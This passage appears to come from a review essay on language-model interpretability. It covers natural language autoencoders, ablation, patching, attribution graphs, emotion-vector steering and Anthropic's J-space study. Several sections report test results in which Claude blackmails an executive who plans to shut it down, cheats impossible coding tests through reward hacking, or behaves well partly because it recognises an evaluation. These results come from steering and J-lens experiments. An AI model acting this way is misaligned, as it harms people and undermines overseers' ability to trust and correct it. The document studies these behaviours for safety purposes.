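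Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty. In an informal trial, simply prompting a model already detected made-up facts well, so an oracle may add little to some everyday tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a follow-up from June 2026, still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

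A question can also lead an oracle towards a false answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percentage points. Their alternative at Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), asks no question. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation ĥ:

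h → text → ĥ

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

A sparse autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds activations, but through a list of feature strengths instead of English. In an NLA, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from those texts. The researchers' NLAs recovered between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variation in activations, on a scale where a reconstructor that always returns the average activation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

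The loss does not require readable English, and some early versions drifted into garbled text even as their scores rose. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser also learned its style from these summaries, which is one reason to be careful with descriptions that read like a train of thought.

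NLAs often invent things. When the input was about Korean history, one description claimed that it mentioned a particular chronicle, which it did not. The researchers used several checks:

- **Comparison with the input.** Another model extracted claims about the text and judged whether they were true. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations.
- **Repetition.** Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
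- **Deletion.** Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
- **Rewriting.** Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models had probably not developed a private code.

The first check works only for claims about the input. A transcript cannot confirm a description's claim that Claude suspects a test, so the researchers changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

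These percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly Claude suspects anything. The team counted a transcript if any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens produced a description that expressed suspicion. In a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, this method found fewer cases than reading Claude's written reasoning did.

### Outside tests of the descriptions

Several later studies examined what a good reconstruction shows about the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one publicly released NLA, using its own reconstructor to score descriptions. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than the same description with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly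 better than chance. Training never compares a true description with a nearly identical false one, so it does little to make the verbaliser get every detail right.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats an old objection to decoders, that an accurate reconstruction shows that the text fits the activation but not what the activation contributes to the model's output. A description can get the theme right but invent the activation's role, and the reconstruction score may hardly change.

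*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) slowed the growth of invented claims in three families of open models by changing the signal that trains the verbaliser. The system models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than predicting a single one, and the verbaliser learns from how likely the real activation is under that model. Anthropic had found that the rate of invented claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, so the growth may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it.

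Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but using it for longer made them vague and full of hedges. The reconstruction score was also an unreliable guide to usefulness, since it kept rising while the descriptions became less informative about how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written.

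Their work also shows how much the baseline matters. The small model Qwen3-8B was better at naming an author's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the author's essay, so the descriptions revealed information that the model could not report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone, which leaves less for a description to add. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other methods that read activations were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

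## Interventions: removing, stimulating and tracing parts of a model

A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones perfectly even if the model doesn't use the difference. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes too. If a neuron merely responds to the same words as the parts of the model that produce an answer, switching it off should leave the answer unchanged.

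Neuroscientists can rarely run this experiment cleanly on people. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that researchers depend on patients with brain damage or on magnetic stimulation, which is coarse. Optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, is more precise, but studies of this kind use it only in animals. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, and researchers have rarely tested the patient beforehand. In a language model, researchers can change a single activation, rerun the same prompt and then undo the change.

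### Ablation

An ablation experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a part of the model, such as a neuron or an attention head, and a task.
2. Measure how well the intact model does the task.
3. Run the same prompts again, but replace the part's activations with zero or with their average over many texts.
4. Compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing other parts of the same size, and with the drop on other tasks.

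The comparisons matter because removing enough of any model will damage it. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one patient's lesion impairs speech but not arithmetic and another patient's does the reverse. With only the first patient, the explanation might be that speech is more fragile than arithmetic.

Setting a part's output to zero can disrupt the model even when the part carries no information. Suppose a part outputs about 10 on every text, and a later layer subtracts 10 from what it receives. Zeroing the part sends about −10 through the rest of the model, while replacing its output with its average changes almost nothing. Hanna and colleagues warn that activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance after zeroing may only show that the model was in a state it never normally enters. Averages are safer, though they can also produce unusual states.

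Even a clean result from removing a part shows only that the model needs it, not what the part does. A petrol car won't start without its battery, but the battery doesn't turn the wheels. Lesion experiments on a microprocessor had the same problem.

### A brain-imaging test for language units

One ablation study borrowed its method for choosing the parts directly from neuroscience. To find the brain's language network, researchers scan volunteers while they read sentences and then lists of non-words, and look for regions that respond more to the sentences. They call this test a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer and scored each of these units with a t-test:

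t = (average size on sentences − average size on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation size in the two conditions. The highest-scoring units became the model's "language units". An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 residual-stream entries in each, or 131,072 units in total, so the top 1% is about 1,310 units.

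The researchers then zeroed the language units in ten models. After losing the top 1%, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but after losing as many random units, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing 0.125% of units, about 164 in the Llama model, caused a large drop on three language benchmarks. The drop, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. The language units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did, at least when the researchers used only a few units.

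The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted one localizer for demanding reasoning, which contrasts hard and easy arithmetic, and another for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for theory of mind in only four.

The comparison with patients also fails. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still calculate, reason and work out what someone else believes. A text model receives every task in words, so it can't do any of them without its language units. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reasoning depends on separate parts of the model.

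Hanna and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the localizer may have picked up units with unusually large activations. These outliers can be up to 20 times larger than other activations in the same layer, and even rounding them imprecisely can ruin a model, so they would explain the damage without any language network. The t-test offers some protection, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But if the localizer selected outliers for another reason, the random control would not reveal it, since a random 1% of units would contain very few of them. A better control would use random units with equally large activations.

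Two members of the original team helped run a tougher test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). Jamaa and colleagues applied the localizers for theory of mind and mathematics to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. As controls, they removed random units and the units that were least active during the task. Removing the least active units sometimes hurt performance more than removing the most active ones. Removing units picked by the mathematics localizer often hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing those picked by the theory-of-mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method may not find the units that matter.

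Ranking units by their estimated effect on the output avoids one of these problems. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much the model's loss depends on each neuron. In all 17 models tested, removing the neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese significantly more than English. Removing those selected for English did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese, so there was no clean double dissociation. The sum of the two effects was positive in every model, but a strong Chinese effect alone could make it positive. Ranking the neurons a different way reversed the asymmetry.

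Localizers are about as direct a transfer from neuroscience as the second step of the investors' argument could require. In AI models, they have produced one striking result, for language, but its interpretation is disputed, and results elsewhere have been weak.

### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids arbitrary replacement values by taking them from another run of the same model. Hanna and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". To test one attention head, a researcher can proceed as follows:

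1. Run the model on the "keys" prompt and save the head's activations.
2. Run it on the "key" prompt.
3. Run it on the "key" prompt again, but insert the head's saved activations from the "keys" run.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards "are".

A convenient score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. The share of the effect that the patch restores is then:

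share restored = (patched score − "key" score) / ("keys" score − "key" score)

Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| "Keys" prompt | 0.8 |
| "Key" prompt | −0.6 |
| "Key" prompt with one head from the "keys" run | 0.45 |

The share restored is (0.45 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.05 / 1.4, or 75%. Shares for different parts need not add up to 100%. If one head passes the information to another, patching either can restore the same 75%. A high share is also not always informative. Patching the embedding of "keys" restores 100% because it turns the input back into the original prompt.

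Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that signals that a verb should come next does so in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not produce a verb without it.

To test a whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the "keys" prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the "key" prompt. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is enough to do the task. Testing millions of connections one at a time would take too long, so they estimate each connection's effect from gradients and look for the smallest set that keeps at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuit for matching verbs to subjects contained 0.71% of the model's connections.

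Hanna and colleagues did this for ten tasks in five open models. Five tasks tested grammar, word forms and word meanings, and five tested skills such as recalling capitals or tracking which object is in which box. If models had a unified language network, circuits for the language tasks should share many connections. To measure this, they divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for two language tasks and only slightly lower, 0.11, for a language task and another kind of task. However, a circuit for one language task performed better on other language tasks than on the remaining tasks. Whether the model has a language network therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare the circuits' connections or their performance.

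Closely related tasks may share more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied AlKhamissi and colleagues' selection method to pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found common units for several kinds of agreement.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the best-known early circuit in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences.

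Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They developed path patching, which changes a head's effect along chosen routes through the model and leaves its other effects alone. They found 26 heads, most of which contribute to a three-step procedure:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John".
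3. "Name mover" heads copy the name that still receives attention, which is "Mary".

In the intact model, the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John" by 3.56 on average. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the difference fell to about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They left the MLP layers in place, so the result describes only the attention heads.

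When they then removed all the name movers at once, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Stroke patients can also recover abilities as other parts of the brain compensate, but that usually takes weeks or months. GPT-2's backup heads took over within the same run, without any learning. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the network to tolerate damage. A researcher who tried only this ablation could conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

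The circuit also failed the hardest test. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model would damage both similarly. This was true of heads chosen at random and of whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart, 87% of the original difference.

The circuit did predict a weakness. Since the model identifies "John" by its repetition, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. But they concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, so the result doesn't show an advantage over trying out prompts.

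### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of attention heads show where information goes but reveal little about its content. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

The method starts with a replacement model, which researchers build by training a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers with sparse features. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the layer's computation. "Cross-layer" means a feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

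For each prompt, the researchers then build an attribution graph:

1. They run the prompt through Claude and save the attention patterns.
2. They replace the MLP neurons with the transcoder's features, keep the saved attention patterns fixed, and add error terms to make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by the effective weight of the connection.
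4. They remove the weak contributions, label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

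A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude. They tested this graph by setting groups of features in Claude itself to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital almost unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

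They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than some other wrong answer would have been, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. Anthropic has since made similar swaps in the J-space, a set of patterns for concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

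The rhyming experiment, in which subtracting "rabbit" led Claude to end its line with "habit", also began with a graph. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected Claude to find a rhyme only at the last word. Steering these features changed the final word only when it was done at the line break. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, such as the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers injected words in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed them or because Claude does not always plan.

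Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample, and say even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. For example, when Claude gives the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to go through attention, which the graph cannot show.

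Some of the effects that appear to confirm a graph are guaranteed in advance, because the checks hold features in earlier layers at chosen values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Claude's answers.

They say that a trained person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. At that rate, studying 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and explain about 250 of them satisfactorily. They also warn that an audit using this method would have a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety. The method shows that some of a commercial model's reasoning can be inspected, but it doesn't come close to supporting the third step of the investors' argument, that understanding keeps up with the models.

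### Telling similar features apart

Later work has tried to predict which features will affect a model's output without having to intervene on them first. In an informal update from May 2026, Anthropic describes two features that were both active on the word "green" and were most active on similar excerpts. A researcher reading their labels would expect both to help a model answer a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

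The two differed in the features they connected to. The one that mattered connected to features for naming colours. The other connected to features for the colour codes that web designers use, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

The researchers tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

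| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top excerpts | 0.457 |
| Top excerpts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Top excerpts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections help, but the best score is still closer to random than to perfect. With only ten groups, the exact numbers don't mean much. The near-random score for top excerpts is more serious, because researchers usually label features from such excerpts.

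### Steering and the emotion vectors

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + α · v

The vector v represents a concept, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Researchers often compute v as the difference between average activations, as in representation engineering.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 topics, and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

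The vectors reacted to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the number in the dose, from a safe amount to a dangerous one, changed how active the vectors were. The vectors also predicted which of two activities the model preferred, and steering with them shifted those preferences. Steering had a larger effect for emotions whose vectors had tracked the preferences more closely (a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions).

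The researchers then tried the vectors on two kinds of bad behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an assistant at a company and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In the other, it is asked to write code that passes impossible tests, and it can either admit that it can't or cheat (known as reward hacking). A strength of 0.05 in the table means a push equal to 5% of the average length of the model's activation vectors.

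| Behaviour | Away from "desperate" | Towards "desperate" | Away from "calm" | Towards "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (strength 0.05) | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Reward hacking (stronger steering, up to about 0.1) | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

Because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, general damage to the model can't explain these results. Steering towards "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, as did steering towards "happy", so not every unpleasant emotion raised it. In one coding task, steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat every time, but its written reasoning showed no clear signs of desperation. Someone who read only the transcript would miss the internal cause.

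But strong steering can be misleading. Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with. The blackmail rate alone could therefore suggest that extreme anger had made the model safer. Electrical stimulation of a brain raises a similar problem, because it can make many neurons fire together in a way that ordinary experience never does. Both interventions show what a system can do, but it may not behave that way without them.

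Steering can also replace one fault with another. Steering Claude towards "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering it away made it harsher. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed with a user who claimed to paint future events. When steered towards "loving", it encouraged the delusion, and when steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

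Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for these patterns, and stress that they do not imply that Claude feels anything.

### Prompting as the baseline

A developer who wants a calmer model could also just ask for one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on up to 500 concepts, using two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to work a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean:

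score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that constantly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The researchers also measured how well most of the methods could detect each concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
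|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, especially on the larger model. With every method, stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers were not hostile to interpretability, as one of them, Christopher Potts, later defended it against its sceptics.

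The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but nearly the worst for making the model express it. A direction that separates two kinds of text very well may have little influence on what the model writes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor result. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, the best features then came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but still fell short of prompting.

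The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders. In *AxBench*, each method has to produce concepts from a supplied list, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags. The simpler labels also improved prompting results. The study does show that some features do what their labels suggest, which is valuable for checking an explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering less useful for controlling a product and describe it as a "controlled" form of damage to the model.

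## A theory of the brain tested in Claude: the global workspace

Localizers gave AI researchers a procedure from neuroscience, with mixed results. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried using a theory instead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they asked whether Claude has anything like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think lets people reason deliberately and talk about what they know. No other recent study of a frontier model has used a theory of the brain so thoroughly as a guide, so this one is a good place to look for support for step 2 of the investors' argument.

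### From the brain to five properties

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) trace the theory to Bernard Baars, who proposed it in 1988. Baars pictured the brain as a collection of specialised processors for tasks such as recognising faces and parsing sentences. These work in parallel, mostly without the person's awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or use it in a new way. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, working with Jean-Pierre Changeux, later proposed that neurons with long fibres connecting distant parts of the cortex do the broadcasting. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory.

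Gurnee and colleagues derived five properties that a workspace in a language model should have:

- **Report.** The model can name the workspace's contents when asked.
- **Directed modulation.** Instructions can bring a concept into the workspace and keep it there.
- **Internal reasoning.** The workspace holds the unspoken steps between a question and its answer.
- **Flexible generalisation.** Many different operations can use the same contents.
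- **Selectivity.** Routine processing goes on without the workspace.

All five concern what a system can do with information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether any subjective experience comes with it.

They searched only for the first property, and then tested whether the representations they had found also had the other four.

### Deriving the J-lens

To find concepts that Claude is ready to put into words, the researchers asked how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model says at that point or later. For small changes, the relationship is roughly linear:

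change at the last layer ≈ K × change at layer ℓ

K is a Jacobian, a table of the derivative of every entry at the last layer with respect to every entry at layer ℓ. (In practice, the team used the last layer but one.) K is different for every text and every pair of positions, so the researchers averaged it:

J = average of K over starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 prompts

The averaging matters most. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and consider how strongly a small increase in each one raises the score for the word "spider":

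| | Effect of the first entry | Effect of the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The second entry has a bigger effect in each prompt, but that effect depends on the context and cancels out in the average. The first entry makes "spider" more likely in both prompts. Averaging therefore picks out a general readiness to say a word and removes effects specific to a particular text.

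To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's own final steps, with W as the unembedding table:

J-lens readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The output is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Each token also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the table W J.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. It works well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a table for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On a question that required Claude to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the J-lens ranked "Mars" first in some layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" in almost every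 layer.

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so any activation is some mixture of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of mixtures that use only a few of them, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₅v₂₅ + remainder, where every aᵢ ≥ 0

The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

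### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers. The copied sentence contained no sign of either task.

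Telling Claude to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling Claude to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. People told not to think of a white bear have the same trouble.

To find out whether Claude uses these concepts, the team swapped them. A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word was in the prompt. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

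Claude seems to compute the animal first and then the answer from it, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the vector for "ant" simply contained a little of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Other directions might work just as well as the J-space. To check, the researchers found a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside, and swapped each part separately:

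| What the researchers swapped | Reports: new concept among the top five answers | Reasoning: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part of the concept vector inside the J-space held only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the reporting test and roughly 10–15% in the reasoning test. This is the best evidence that the J-space has a special role, because the concept vectors came from a different method and lay mostly outside the J-space.

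The test of flexible generalisation went less well. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as it should if many operations read the same vector. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. They failed most often with number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space.

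### Which abilities need the J-space

The theory also predicts that some abilities will be unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked about one passage, Claude said its language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results on eight passages followed the same pattern.

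Claude also tracks the length of a line of text so that it can break lines in the right place. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of one line, numbers appeared and Claude correctly said 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer to 65.

The broadest test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token in a range of layers. The researchers kept the vectors for words Claude was about to say, since removing those would have damaged its answers directly. Even the strongest version of the test barely affected Claude's performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a given text. But it reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero, and performance on analogies, translation and sonnets fell well below that of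 the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the written steps then served some of the J-space's function.

However, the distinction between automatic and deliberate tasks is partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space, but they concede that they can't predict whether a new task will need it.

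### Capacity, broadcast and ignition

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in a typical position, but many of them describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. For comparison, Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. When the list was of animals instead, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including animals Claude had not read yet.

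Some parts of the model seem to specialise in spreading the J-space's contents. MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads, the top 1% by the researchers' measures, copies these vectors from one position to another. When the researchers injected a concept into Claude's activations and asked it what it noticed, it named the concept in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% after they switched off these heads, but switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate.

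The neuroscientists' main complaint about the first draft was that it did not show ignition. When a faint image or sound becomes conscious, activity in the brain jumps after about a quarter of a second to a strong, widespread state. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes the jump and sometimes doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache suggested presenting Claude with stimuli of graded strength, and the final paper includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries:

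input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

In early layers, the activations moved smoothly from country B to country A as α rose from 0 to 1. Starting a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed near B and then switched abruptly to A.

A sharp switch is only part of ignition. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) points out that a language model with fixed weights always produces the same activations for the same input, so any variation between trials must come from different inputs. This can mislead a test designed for brains. If concepts have different thresholds, some will be above theirs and some below at any given strength, which looks like two states even when every response is smooth. In simulations, van Rooyen found that the statistical models from one brain test wrongly detected two states in 989 of 12,000 smooth datasets,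 and in 651 of 1,000 when the thresholds varied most. Gurnee and colleagues measured α relative to each sentence's own threshold, which protects their main result from this mistake.

Dehaene and Naccache list two other differences. Their theory predicts cells dedicated to the workspace, but the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The brain's workspace also depends on loops that keep activity going, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. They think the succession of layers and the model's rereading of its own output may partly make up for the lack of such loops. Despite these reservations, they call the study a landmark, though they have a stake in the theory it supports because they developed it.

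Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that Claude can report and reason with some of its representations, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream also connects separate modules, as the brain theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules.

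### Reading unspoken suspicions and aims

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on safety problems, including a blackmail test like the one in the study of emotion vectors. Before Claude had written anything, the readout contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team then removed the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

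This suggests that some of Claude's good behaviour in the test depended on recognising it as a test, although it still refused in 93% of runs. Neel Nanda, who wrote the third commentary, offers a more mundane explanation for part of the effect. Removing the vector for "fictional" may just stop Claude from writing the word, and the word's absence then changes its later reasoning.

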